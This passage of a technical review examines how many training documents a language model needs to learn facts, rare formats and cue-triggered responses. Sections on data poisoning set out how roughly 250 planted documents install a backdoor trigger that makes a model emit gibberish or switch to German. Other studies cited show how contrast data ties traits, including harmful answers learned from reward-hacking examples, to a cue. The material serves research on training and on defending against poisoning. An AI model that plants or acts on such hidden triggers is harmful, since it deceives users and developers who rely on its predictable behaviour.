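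Counts can also be too low. A sentence-level count misses a fact that an article spreads over two sentences, or one that refers to its subject as "the company". And a popular subject appears in many related texts that help the model guess. A cutoff of 108 documents therefore describes one model and one corpus, and a developer can't treat it as the number of documents to write.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

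A model can see a fact more than a thousand times and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people to teach them how to answer questions. They then tested the models on questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had also seen.

When each person had a single, fixed biography, the models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with more than 99 percent accuracy. They could answer almost none of the test questions. A model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after 1,350 passes through the data, so neither more exposures nor a larger model solved the problem. Varying the text did:

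| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One text, sentences in fixed order | 9.7 percent |
| The same six sentences in one random order | 4.4 percent |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 percent |
| Five rewordings, sentences in fixed order | 41 percent |
| Five rewordings, each in random order | 96.6 percent |

More than half of the 9.7 percent came from birth dates, which always came right after the name. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal activations at various points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed text per person, the classifier could rarely identify the employer until the words just before it. When the model had trained on five shuffled rewordings per person, the classifier could identify nearly all six facts right after the name.

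In the first case, the model had learned which employer follows a particular series of birth date, birth city, university and field of study, but had not linked the employer to the person. A question provides only the name, so the model lacks the context it needs. The *Hubble* models, which could complete an identification code only after the full biography, may have failed for the same reason.

Repeating the person's full name also helps. In the five rewordings with a fixed order, the classifier identified the employer right after the name in 5.5 percent of cases. When every sentence used the full name instead of "she", it did so in 98.1 percent. This suggests that documents about Alder should repeat the name and not always introduce its honesty after the same three facts about its maker.

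A real corpus might make some of this unnecessary. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies for some people also improved answers about people with only one biography, apparently because the model learned to store facts with names in general. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining also helped, and the model then correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the others, even with a single biography each. Web text has plenty of both variety and questions, but the *Hubble* models trained on it too, so general variety isn't enough to make a model recall every planted fact.

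### What a model gains and loses between exposures

The threshold model adds up exposures without accounting for what happens between them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied those intervals. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from partway through, adding passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared only once, while others appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time.

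At every step, the researchers measured the log probability the model gave to a short phrase completing a test sentence. Some test sentences came from the passage, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several of its statements. The probability jumped after each exposure and then fell again. The jump was largest for sentences from the passage and smallest for those that required combining statements.

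Let ℓ be this log probability. The gain from an exposure is the highest value of ℓ shortly afterwards minus its value just before. The share of the total gain that the model still retains *t* steps after the last peak is

R(t) = (ℓ at *t* steps after the last peak − ℓ before the first exposure) ÷ (ℓ at the last peak − ℓ before the first exposure)

R is 1 when the model has lost nothing and 0 when it has returned to its starting level. R fell almost linearly with the logarithm of *t*, so the model loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

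Forgetting can greatly increase the number of exposures needed. The invented fact from before has a threshold of 3 and a gain of 0.1 per exposure, so it takes 30 exposures without forgetting. If the model keeps only a fixed share *k* of its progress until the next exposure, its progress approaches a ceiling of 0.1 / (1 − *k*). If it keeps 98 percent, the ceiling is 5 and it passes the threshold after 46 exposures. If it keeps 95 percent, the ceiling is 2, so no number of exposures at that spacing is enough.

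Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact the learnability threshold. They propose that models fail to learn rare facts, however long training lasts, because the intervals between exposures exceed this threshold. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but models further along in pretraining gained no more than earlier ones. With batches a sixteenth of the usual size, each exposure had a larger effect, but the model forgot faster, and the estimated amount of text needed to erase the gain shrank by a factor of dozens.

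Repeating the same passage produced larger jumps than paraphrasing it, even on reworded test sentences. The model also tended to forget repeated passages faster, and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure the two methods were at similar levels. These results support paraphrasing much less strongly than Allen-Zhu and Li's do, but the experiments measured different things. Even if a phrase becomes more probable in a sentence that supplies most of the context, the model may still be unable to answer a question that supplies only a name. Ten exposures also leave a model little time to become dependent on one wording.

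The learnability threshold is an extrapolation, since Chang and colleagues followed the models for only about 2,000 steps. It fits a result from Liu and colleagues, whose OLMo model answered about 80 percent of the English questions after 50,000 steps and hardly improved over the next 350,000, although the additional text must have repeated many of the facts it was missing. Lu and Zhang's results suggest that models can learn a fact even when its exposures are far apart. In their web-text runs, facts with 10 exposures came up only about once every 3,000 steps, and the models still recalled roughly a fifth of them, though some of those may have had their last exposures shortly before training ended.

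## Rare formats and responses tied to a cue

Formats and cued responses are patterns that a model has to apply to text it has never seen. Some take surprisingly little direct evidence to learn, often because other text in the corpus already supports them, even though applying a pattern seems harder than reproducing a passage or fact from the training text.

### A construction that models partly learn without examples

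English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", in which a singular article precedes a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied how small models learn this construction from a corpus of 100 million words. They found 2,448 instances in the corpus, about 0.02 percent of the utterances. Training made up to 20 passes through the corpus, which gave each model up to 49,000 exposures to the construction.

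The test used 2,027 phrases that did not occur in the corpus. Each came with four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The researchers scored each version by how much more probable the model made it than the frequencies of its words alone would:

score = (1 / length) × log [ p_model(phrase | preceding text) / p_frequency(phrase) ]

An answer counted as correct only if the proper phrase scored higher than all four corrupted ones, so guessing would give 6.25 percent. The models got about 70 percent right. Misra and Mahowald then removed every instance they had detected and trained new models, which still got 47 percent right.

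To find out where this ability came from, the researchers also removed related constructions from the corpus. These were 62,744 phrases that treat a plural quantity as a single unit, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go". Models trained without these phrases or direct instances gave unseen instances a probability 36.5 percent lower on average. Removing a large random set of other utterances had a smaller effect. When the direct instances stayed in the corpus, the models depended much less on the related phrases.

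A pattern with no related constructions was harder to learn. The researchers replaced every phrase like "a beautiful five days" with an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days", and trained models on the result. These models scored 43 percent on the original order, which they had not seen, and lower on the ungrammatical order they were trained on.

The researchers also tested the effect of variety by splitting the direct instances into two halves, one with many different words in the open slots and one with the same words repeated. Models trained on the varied half usually gave new instances higher scores, although varying only the numerals made little difference. The tests covered only the construction's form, so a model could pass them without understanding what the phrase means.

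These results suggest that the number of examples needed to teach a format depends on what the corpus already contains. Many technical documents end with a list of limitations, so a model could probably learn from few examples to end its reports with a section called "Known errors". It would probably need more examples to learn a layout that no other document resembles.

Rare items can still be hard to learn when the corpus contains related text. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested 16 small models on sentences in which a rare word appears either in its proper place or swapped with another, as in "The boat is sleeping on the mat". Accuracy was much lower for words that occurred only a few times than for frequent words. But for the same number of occurrences, models on average learned a word better from a corpus of 100 million words than from one of 10 million.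 In *Hubble*, by contrast, models memorized passages with a fixed number of copies less well when the corpus was larger. Additional text can apparently weaken memorization of an exact string and still help a model learn a word, because it teaches the model more about the language around the word.

### Translation ability from a small share of the text

A passage followed by its translation is another rare format, and a model that can continue it can translate. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, could translate although nobody had deliberately given it translation examples. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for the source of this ability in PaLM's training data. They found that 1.4 percent of the training texts mixed English with another language, and that 0.34 percent contained at least one sentence together with its translation.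 They counted more than 30 million such pairs across 44 languages.

They then trained smaller models with and without this text. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a reference translation. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, the score of a model with 1 billion parameters fell from 12.5 to 5.1 when ordinary mixed-language text replaced the examples that contained translations. Those examples made up 0.5 percent of the data. The score of a model with 8 billion parameters fell less, from 24.0 to 22.2.

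Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with closer control over the kinds of text. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters, each on English and one other language. Removing the 2 percent of documents that mix languages lowered the average score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only those that contain translations, about a seventh of the documents removed, brought the score back to 20.2. Documents that switch between languages without translating were five times as common, but restoring only those raised the score to just 12.4. The models needed text that shows which words in the two languages correspond.

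Although 0.5 percent is a small share, in the PaLM experiments it came to 270,590 training examples of 2,048 tokens each, or about 550 million tokens. Translation also requires thousands of word correspondences, which a handful of documents could not contain.

When such text appears in training also matters. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) compares models that receive the same translations at the beginning of training, at the end, or throughout. When the translations came first, the model learned to translate but lost the ability completely after the translations ran out.

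A model can also have an ability that the usual prompt fails to bring out. Most researchers prompted PaLM for a translation with the English name of the target language and a colon, such as "French:". Briakou and colleagues noticed that the training data also contained labels in the language itself, such as "Français:". With these labels, PaLM produced the right language in 97 percent of its translations out of English, compared with 69 percent with the English labels. Testing with only one prompt format can therefore overstate how many examples a model needs.

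### A fixed number of documents for a cued response

Security researchers have studied cued responses most closely, because an attacker could plant documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. They call this data poisoning and call a hidden response to a cue a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents a backdoor requires when the model and its corpus grow together.

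The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of the eight combinations of model and corpus, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the corpus and trained three models per setting, 72 in total. In the planted documents, gibberish followed a particular cue. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the cue and continue text normally otherwise.

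The researchers tested each model on 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the cue, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 with the cue as a success, since it meant the text had noticeably broken down.

With 100 documents, the response did not take hold. With 250 it did at every size, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) had instead planted a fixed share of 0.1 percent. The table shows how far apart the two measures are (most of the figures follow from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter):

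| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a share of 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035 percent | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011 percent | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003 percent | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016 percent | about 155,000 |

The earlier work showed that 0.1 percent was enough, but it did not show that a model needs that much. Zhang and colleagues also trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so they could not separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their share of the training data.

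"Near-constant" is a fair description of these results, but the experiment tested only widely spaced document counts. The true minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could differ by a factor of two between the smallest and largest models without affecting the final outcomes. The training curves are better evidence because the response appeared after a similar number of planted documents at every model size, especially in the runs with 500 documents. These results don't establish whether the count is also near-constant for other targets.

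#### Switching to German

Gibberish is an easy target because the model only has to stop producing sensible text. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested whether a model could learn to switch from English to German after the cue, which requires coherent output. To save compute, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. They varied the share of planted text between 0.1 and 5 percent. Again, success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen.

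The models almost never switched languages without the cue, and they mostly ignored phrases that resembled it. In one set of runs, the models at first responded to some similar phrases, but they stopped soon after they began training on ordinary text again.

Packing more planted examples into each batch increased the number needed to instill the behavior. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates containing the pattern, and examples in the same batch share one update. This is a reason for a developer with few documents to spread them across more batches.

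The count also depends on the learning rate. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to make the same switch. It took 50 to 90 cued examples to reach 80 percent success, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number from 90 to 20. Counts from one training setup are therefore hard to apply to another.

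#### What happens after the planted documents

The response faded slowly when the Pythia models continued pretraining on ordinary text. It faded much faster when they were trained on examples that directly contradicted it. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples in which the user asks in German and the assistant answers in English reduced the cued response almost to zero.

This was a simulation, and a developer's real post-training would not target one planted habit so precisely. Other results on persistence are mixed. Souly and colleagues report that in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a gibberish response survived fine-tuning and preference training, while a cue for answering harmful requests mostly did not. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that cued behaviors survived post-training more often in larger models, although they had taught the behaviors by fine-tuning, not in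 pretraining.

Anthropic, which helped run the experiment, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they left open whether complex behaviors, such as a series of actions by an agent, need more data. Their largest corpus was also small by current standards, less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

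Unlike an attacker, a developer who wants to instill a response also controls post-training and can reinforce the response there. But 250 documents are at most a rough guide for simple responses that the documents show openly. We can't tell from the experiment how many documents are needed if they only hint at the response, or if the model is supposed to extend it to unfamiliar situations.

### When examples work only with contrast

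If every document with the cue is also unusual in some other way, such as being a bug report, the training data don't establish whether the response belongs to the cue or to bug reports. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this ambiguity can keep a model from learning a cued response at all, and that adding examples without the response can fix it. The name refers to homeopathy's pseudoscientific claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger. All their experiments with language models used fine-tuning, so the effect remains untested in pretraining.

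In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to answer everything in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier work had shown that a copy of the same model can pick up a trait from such data. The researchers trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of the lists and asked it everyday questions, such as "Tell me a short story."

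The fresh copy never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction to use German. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German for 72.0 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

Longer training does not explain the difference. When the researchers trained a copy on the 5,000 cued examples for as many steps as the mixture took, it still gave no German answers. With 100,000 cued examples and no contrast, German answers never exceeded 4 percent.

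The effect also appeared when the training answers showed something of the trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with a name from the 1830s that is no longer in use. They wanted to see whether the model would take on a 19th-century persona when it answered other questions. It did so in 8.1 percent of its answers to Michael, and in 71.9 percent after they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use. (The model that graded the answers was lenient. In a sample of positive grades for another model, a human rater confirmed only 55.5 percent.)

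#### Which contrast helps

The contrasting examples have to resemble the cued ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the ordinary number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. Replacing only half weakened the effect. Removing the names from every example also eliminated the German answers, since nothing then distinguished the two groups.

In a third experiment, the cue was a system prompt, which is text that precedes the conversation and sets the assistant's task. The prompt told the model to care only about passing a grading script, and the training answers passed by exploiting flaws in the grading. The researchers then asked unrelated questions under this prompt and counted harmful answers. Without contrast data, 6.7 percent of answers were harmful. Adding ordinary answers to similar tasks as contrast raised the rate to 15.7 percent, while general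 instructions raised it only to 9.7 percent and math problems did not raise it.

Adding contrasting examples helps only up to a point. In training sets of 30,000 number lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists had the cue. Training on only cued or only contrasting lists produced no German answers. In a second set of runs, the rate peaked when 35 percent of the lists had the cue and was lower overall, so the best mixture is uncertain.

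#### The minimum number of cued examples

Even with plenty of contrast, the model needed enough cued examples. The following rates are for Qwen3-8B with 100,000 contrasting lists and batches of 128 examples, averaged over three runs:

| Cued examples | Highest rate of German answers during training | Rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 500 | 21.3 percent | 18.0 percent |
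| 650 | 40.7 percent | 32.7 percent |
| 1,500 | 78.0 percent | 70.0 percent |
| 5,000 | 86.7 percent | 72.0 percent |

The minimum of about 500 examples is less certain than the table suggests. In another set of three runs with 500 cued examples and the same batch size, one run reached 30 percent and the other two stayed at zero. With batches of 64 or fewer, 500 examples never worked. The model also went through the data ten times, so 500 examples meant 5,000 exposures.

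Repetition was not necessary. The researchers trained some copies once on 50,000 different cued lists and a million contrasting ones, and others ten times on 5,000 cued lists and 100,000 contrasting ones. With the same total number of exposures, the results were similar. The single pass produced 84 percent German answers, and the repeated lists produced 72 to 77 percent.

With 500 cued examples, the effect faded once a batch contained fewer than one of them on average. This limit doesn't apply to all cued responses. Souly and colleagues instilled one with 250 documents spread over as many as 260 billion tokens, even though nearly all of their batches contained none. Their documents showed the response explicitly, so each one probably changed the model much more than a list of numbers that only hints at German.

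### Attributing a response to the task or the cue

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a line to data while penalizing large coefficients. Their model has two features, one for the task (here, continuing a list of numbers) and one for the cue (here, the name Michael).

Let the strength of the trait be 1 in the cued examples and 0 in the contrasting ones. Let *t* be the part that the model attributes to the task and *k* the part that it attributes to the cue. There are *n* cued and *m* contrasting examples. The number *q* measures how similar the contrasting tasks are to the cued ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The fit minimizes

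n(1 − t − k)² + q·m·t² + a·t² + c·k²

The first term is the error on the cued examples, which have both features. The second is the error on the contrasting examples, which have only the task. The last two terms are the penalties, which have the same effect as adding *a* examples of the task alone and *c* examples of the cue alone, all without the trait.

Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*. The task shapes the whole prompt and answer, while the cue is one word, so a small change in how the model handles the task can change its output a lot. Attributing the trait to the task therefore incurs a smaller penalty than attributing it to the cue.

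At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to *t* and *k* are both zero, which gives

(a + q·m)·t = c·k = n(1 − t − k)

These equations express both *t* and the remaining error in terms of *k*. The three parts have to add up to 1, so

k = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m))

The term c/n shrinks with more cued examples, and the last term shrinks with more contrast. Both have to be small before the model attributes most of the trait to the cue. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, the formula gives:

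| Cued examples | Contrasting examples | c/n | c/(a + m) | Part attributed to the cue | German answers at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.03 | 0 percent |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.015 | 30 | 0.03 | at most 4 percent |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.76 | 72 percent |
| 500 | 100,000 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.25 | 18 percent |

In the first row, the model attributes 96 percent of the trait to the task, so the trait hardly shows when Michael asks an everyday question without the task. Using twenty times as many cued examples doesn't change this, because they all contain both the cue and the task. The contrasting examples show the task without the trait, so the cue explains the trait better.

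The close match between the last two columns is partly luck, because the constants are illustrative and the formula predicts how strongly the model associates the trait with the cue, not how often it will answer in German. But the models' internal activations support the idea. The researchers compared the activations of the trained copies with the change that an instruction to speak German causes in the original model. The copy trained only on cued examples had shifted slightly towards German on all prompts. The copy trained on the mixture had shifted about six times as far on prompts with Michael, and hardly at all on the others.

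The regression wrongly predicts that cued examples alone never work. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model from Google, learned the response from about 50,000 of them. For a fixed total and *q* = 1, the regression also predicts that an equal mixture of cued and contrast examples works best, but the measured peaks were at 30 and 35 percent cued examples. It leaves out batch size and the optimizer, and both mattered. When the researchers replaced the usual adaptive optimizer with a simpler one, Gemma never learned to answer Michael in German.

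### Contrasting examples for a wanted response

A developer who wants a response only in rare situations needs to show the model when not to give it. Suppose 1,000 documents show Alder listing its errors when the word "audit" appears, and all of them are reports on computer code. The model might associate the list with code reports rather than with the word "audit". It would then list its errors in every code report, and might not list them when a user asks for an audit of a tax return. Contrasting documents would be similar code reports that contain neither the word "audit" nor the list.

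In most cases that matter for safety, the cue is a situation rather than a word. For example, a developer might want an assistant to ask before it deletes something it can't restore. The best contrasting documents would then show the assistant doing the same kind of work with reversible steps and not asking. If the assistant in the documents always asks, the model can learn to ask about everything, and a test with only irreversible steps would not reveal the problem.

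Ordinary pretraining text already provides some contrast. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the rest of the corpus showed that text normally continues without gibberish. This was probably enough because the cue was a distinctive phrase and the response was unrelated to the surrounding text. In their fine-tuning experiments on harmful requests, where the correct response depended entirely on the cue, they matched every cued example with an uncued one in which the assistant refused. The cued examples in those experiments were therefore only half of the data that taught the distinction.

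No experiment has established how much contrast text a wanted response needs in pretraining. The fine-tuning results suggest that this text should closely match the cued documents, since unrelated text helped little or not at all. Developers would therefore have to write more documents, even if only a few show the response.

Contrast can also confine a behavior to a cue when the developer wants it everywhere. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, which made 19 to 25 percent of its answers to unrelated questions harmful. When they mixed in 30,000 ordinary instructions, the rate fell to 3 to 6 percent, about the level of the original model. In other runs, they added a meaningless tag to 6,000 such examples and mixed in the same ordinary instructions. The model then gave harmful answers to 39 to 44 percent of questions with the tag and less than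 4 percent of questions without it. Good behavior could become tied to a cue in the same way. If every document about Alder has the same unusual layout, a model might learn to report its mistakes only when it sees that layout.

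## Does the number of documents matter, or their share of the data?

A developer normally tests new training documents on a small model first. If they work, the developer has to plan for a full-sized run that may use a hundred times as much text, and decide whether the same documents are still enough or whether their number has to grow with the corpus.

### Two hypotheses

Let *n* be the number of exposures to the target, *L* the average length in tokens of a document that carries it, and *D* the length of the whole training run in tokens. The share of the target is

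f = n × L / D

Under the count hypothesis, a model learns the target once *n* reaches a fixed number n*, however large *D* is. Under the share hypothesis, the model learns it only if *f* exceeds a fixed level f*, so the number of exposures needed is f* × D / L, which grows in proportion to the corpus.

Suppose 1,000 documents are just enough in a run of one trillion tokens. If the corpus grows to ten trillion tokens, the count hypothesis predicts that the same 1,000 documents will still work. The share hypothesis predicts that the developer will need 10,000.

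The hypotheses also predict different results from longer training on an unchanged mixture, which adds exposures but leaves the share the same. If only the count matters, the model eventually learns every target, and halving the share doubles the training time needed. If the share matters, a model trained with a share below f* never learns the target.

The number of exposures needed could also grow with the corpus, but more slowly. The dilution of memorized passages in *Hubble* would fit that.

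The main evidence that a fixed number of documents is enough comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 documents instilled a cued response in corpora of very different sizes. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for fine-tuning, where a small number of examples failed even when they made up almost half of the training set.

### Facts that more exposures did not teach

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a threshold in the share of the data needed for learning facts. They mixed web text with biographies of invented people and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each biography gave five facts in random order, each in one of five wordings. They counted a fact as recalled if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

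The following results are for models with 70 million parameters, 320,000 invented people and 32 billion training tokens. (The middle columns follow from a biography length of about 100 tokens.)

| Biographies as a share of all tokens | Exposures per person | Share of tokens per person | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | about 100 | 0.3 millionths | 0.4 percent |
| 20 percent | about 200 | 0.6 millionths | 0.4 percent |
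| 25 percent | about 250 | 0.8 millionths | 0.8 percent |
| 30 percent | about 300 | 0.9 millionths | 7.3 percent |
| 35 percent | about 350 | 1.1 millionths | 27.5 percent |
| 40 percent | about 400 | 1.3 millionths | 40.4 percent |
| 45 percent | about 450 | 1.4 millionths | 58.1 percent |

Guessing gives about 0.4 percent, so the models learned nothing up to a share of 20 percent.

Exposures and share rise together in this table. To separate them, Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20 percent and trained for 16 times as long. Each person then came up about 3,000 times, but recall stayed near zero. They found the same with a model of 410 million parameters and data on 1.28 million people. At a share of 40 percent, that model recalled 80 percent of the facts after about 100 exposures per person, but at 20 percent it recalled almost none after about 200.

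They also measured how long the smaller model had to train to reach a given level of recall. Above a share of 40 percent, training time was inversely proportional to the share, as the count hypothesis predicts. As the share fell below 40 percent, training time rose much faster than the hypothesis predicts. At 25 percent, training took more than twice as long as predicted even by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

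A threshold in the share also explains part of the difference from Lu and Zhang's experiment with biographies in web text. Their 42.5-million-parameter model reached 20 percent recall after about 10 exposures, while the 70-million-parameter model needed about 330. But each person's share of the tokens was about 0.6 millionths in Lu and Zhang's experiment and one millionth in the other, so the counts differ by a factor of 33 and the shares by a factor of less than 2. The comparison is rough, partly because Lu and Zhang tested only the first token of each answer.

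The threshold depended strongly on model size. With the mixture held constant, recall stayed near zero in smaller models and jumped above 60 percent once the model passed a certain size. That size was larger when the share was lower. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold share, but they trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively, so those runs can't show whether longer training would have helped.

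Simple procedures had thresholds too, though they could be very low. In one test, a model with 70 million parameters had to find the largest of 30 numbers. It got 60 percent of new questions right after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than 0.01 percent of the tokens.

### Competition for limited capacity

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to the limited information a model can store. They compare training to packing a knapsack, because an ideal learner fills its capacity with whatever lowers its average loss most per bit.

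Let *M* be the model's capacity in bits and *r* the share of biographies in the mixture. Let *p* be how often a given fact comes up within the biographies, so that it comes up with frequency r × p in the whole mixture. Storing one more bit about the facts lowers the average loss by

r × p

The value of a bit spent on web text depends on how much the model already knows about it. Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text follows the usual power law, C + A / M^α, where A, C and α are constants. One more bit then lowers the average loss by

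(1 − r) × α × A / M^(α + 1)

The model should store the facts only if the first value is larger. For small *r*, the frequency of a fact must therefore exceed a threshold proportional to

1 / M^(α + 1)

The change is sudden because all the invented people appear equally often, so their facts all become worth storing at the same point. In ordinary text, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty, the overall change would look gradual.

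Larger models have a lower threshold because they have already stored the most useful regularities of web text, so using more capacity on web text helps them less. To test the formula, the researchers trained models on text about 10,000 people, who were mentioned at different frequencies, and looked for the frequency at which recall fell below 80 percent. This threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The formula predicts an exponent of 1.283, based on how the loss on web text fell with model size. The two exponents agree well for such a simple theory, although real models are not ideal learners and could miss facts for other reasons.

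The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula. If a developer enlarges the corpus and keeps the model the same, the number of exposures needed grows in proportion. But developers usually enlarge both, and then the lower threshold compensates for the larger corpus. For a target that needs 1,000 exposures in the original run, the measured exponent gives:

| Rule | Corpus ten times as large, same model | Corpus and model both ten times as large |
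|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed share | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share threshold that falls with model size | 10,000 | about 700 |

An experiment that scales the model and the corpus together can therefore find a nearly constant count even if a share threshold exists.

### Can both findings be true?

In their main comparison, Souly and colleagues scaled the model and the corpus together. Under the capacity formula, the number of documents needed would fall by only about a third from their smallest model to their largest. An experiment with 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss that difference.

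The runs that held model size constant are more informative. Their largest corpus was four times the size of the smallest. One hundred documents were too few even in the smallest corpus, so if the requirement grew in proportion to the corpus, the largest would have needed more than 400. But 250 were enough. This is direct evidence that the cued response doesn't require a fixed share of the data, at least over a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

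Perhaps the poisoned documents' share of the data was always far above the threshold for learning the cued response. The 250 documents made up at least 1.6 millionths of the tokens in every run. In the 70-million-parameter experiment, each person's biography needed a share of about one millionth, and the threshold should be far lower in models with billions of parameters. If so, all the poisoning runs were in the range where only the number of documents matters. This is conjecture, because learning a response to a cue differs from learning a biography, and nobody has kept the 250 documents and enlarged the corpus until the response failed.

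#### One association or thousands of facts

A cued response is a single association, whereas the biographies contained more than a million facts. To test whether the number of facts matters, Gu and colleagues randomly removed some of the 1.28 million people from the data while keeping the biographies' share of the mixture the same. With a quarter of the people left, the model recalled 23.5 percent of all the original facts, nearly every fact it could still have learned. Recall rose to 39.8 percent with 56.25 percent of the people left, but fell back to almost zero with 62.5 percent left.

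The number of facts therefore matters at a given share, because it determines how often each one appears. But the experiment doesn't prove that capacity is the reason. Discarding people from the data also shortens the intervals between exposures to those who remain, so the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured could also explain the improvement.

Shorter wording had a similar effect on real Wikipedia biographies. The researchers added one-line summaries with a person's name, birth date and occupation, and kept the biographies' total share of the data at 10 percent. When the summaries had 10 percent as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned about four times as many facts. At 30 percent, it learned 20 times as many. A developer with a limited share of the data could therefore teach a fact more efficiently by including some very short documents, though a one-line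 rule might not convey a disposition.

The capacity account also suggests that learning the cued response lowered the loss unusually far for the capacity it took up. Each planted document contained hundreds of gibberish tokens, and learning to expect them lowered the model's loss on all of them, whereas learning a person's birthplace lowers the loss on only a few tokens. Nobody has tested whether this difference explains why so few documents were needed.

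#### Exposures per batch

Researchers on both sides have tested the effects of batching, and the results don't explain the disagreement. Gu and colleagues trained with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences, with the same number of exposures. Larger batches put more biographies into each step, but the models still failed when biographies were a low share of the data and succeeded when they were a high share. The outcome depended on how often a biography appeared per token, not per step.

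Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more planted examples when they were packed into the same batches, but 10 to 50 percent of the examples in those batches carried the cue. If a developer spreads a small set of documents through a trillion tokens, their share of every batch will be far lower.

#### Distinctive contexts and contrary text

The cue in the poisoning experiments was a distinctive phrase, so ordinary text rarely trained the model to respond to it differently. A biography shares its vocabulary and sentence patterns with millions of web pages, and training on those pages could disturb what the model has learned from the biography. The cued response would therefore be less sensitive to dilution than the biographical knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment varied how distinctive the context was.

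The absence of contrary text could matter even more for dispositions. Suppose a trillion tokens of web text contain 1,000 stories in which an AI hides its mistakes, and a developer adds 1,000 documents in which Alder reports its own. Ten trillion tokens of similar text would contain 10,000 such stories, ten for each of the developer's documents. If the model's behavior depends on the ratio between the two, the developer has to add more documents as the corpus grows.

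No pretraining experiment has tested whether the number of documents or their share matters by varying the amount of contrary text. Contradictory examples can remove a cued response in fine-tuning, but that doesn't show how many documents a model needs to learn a behavior when it sees supporting and contradictory examples together. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), models' preferences between pairs of named alternatives shifted further as the share of inserted text rose, and the shift shrank after fine-tuning. For a model of a given size, a higher share also meant more exposures to that text, so either the number or the share could explain the result.

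### When to start

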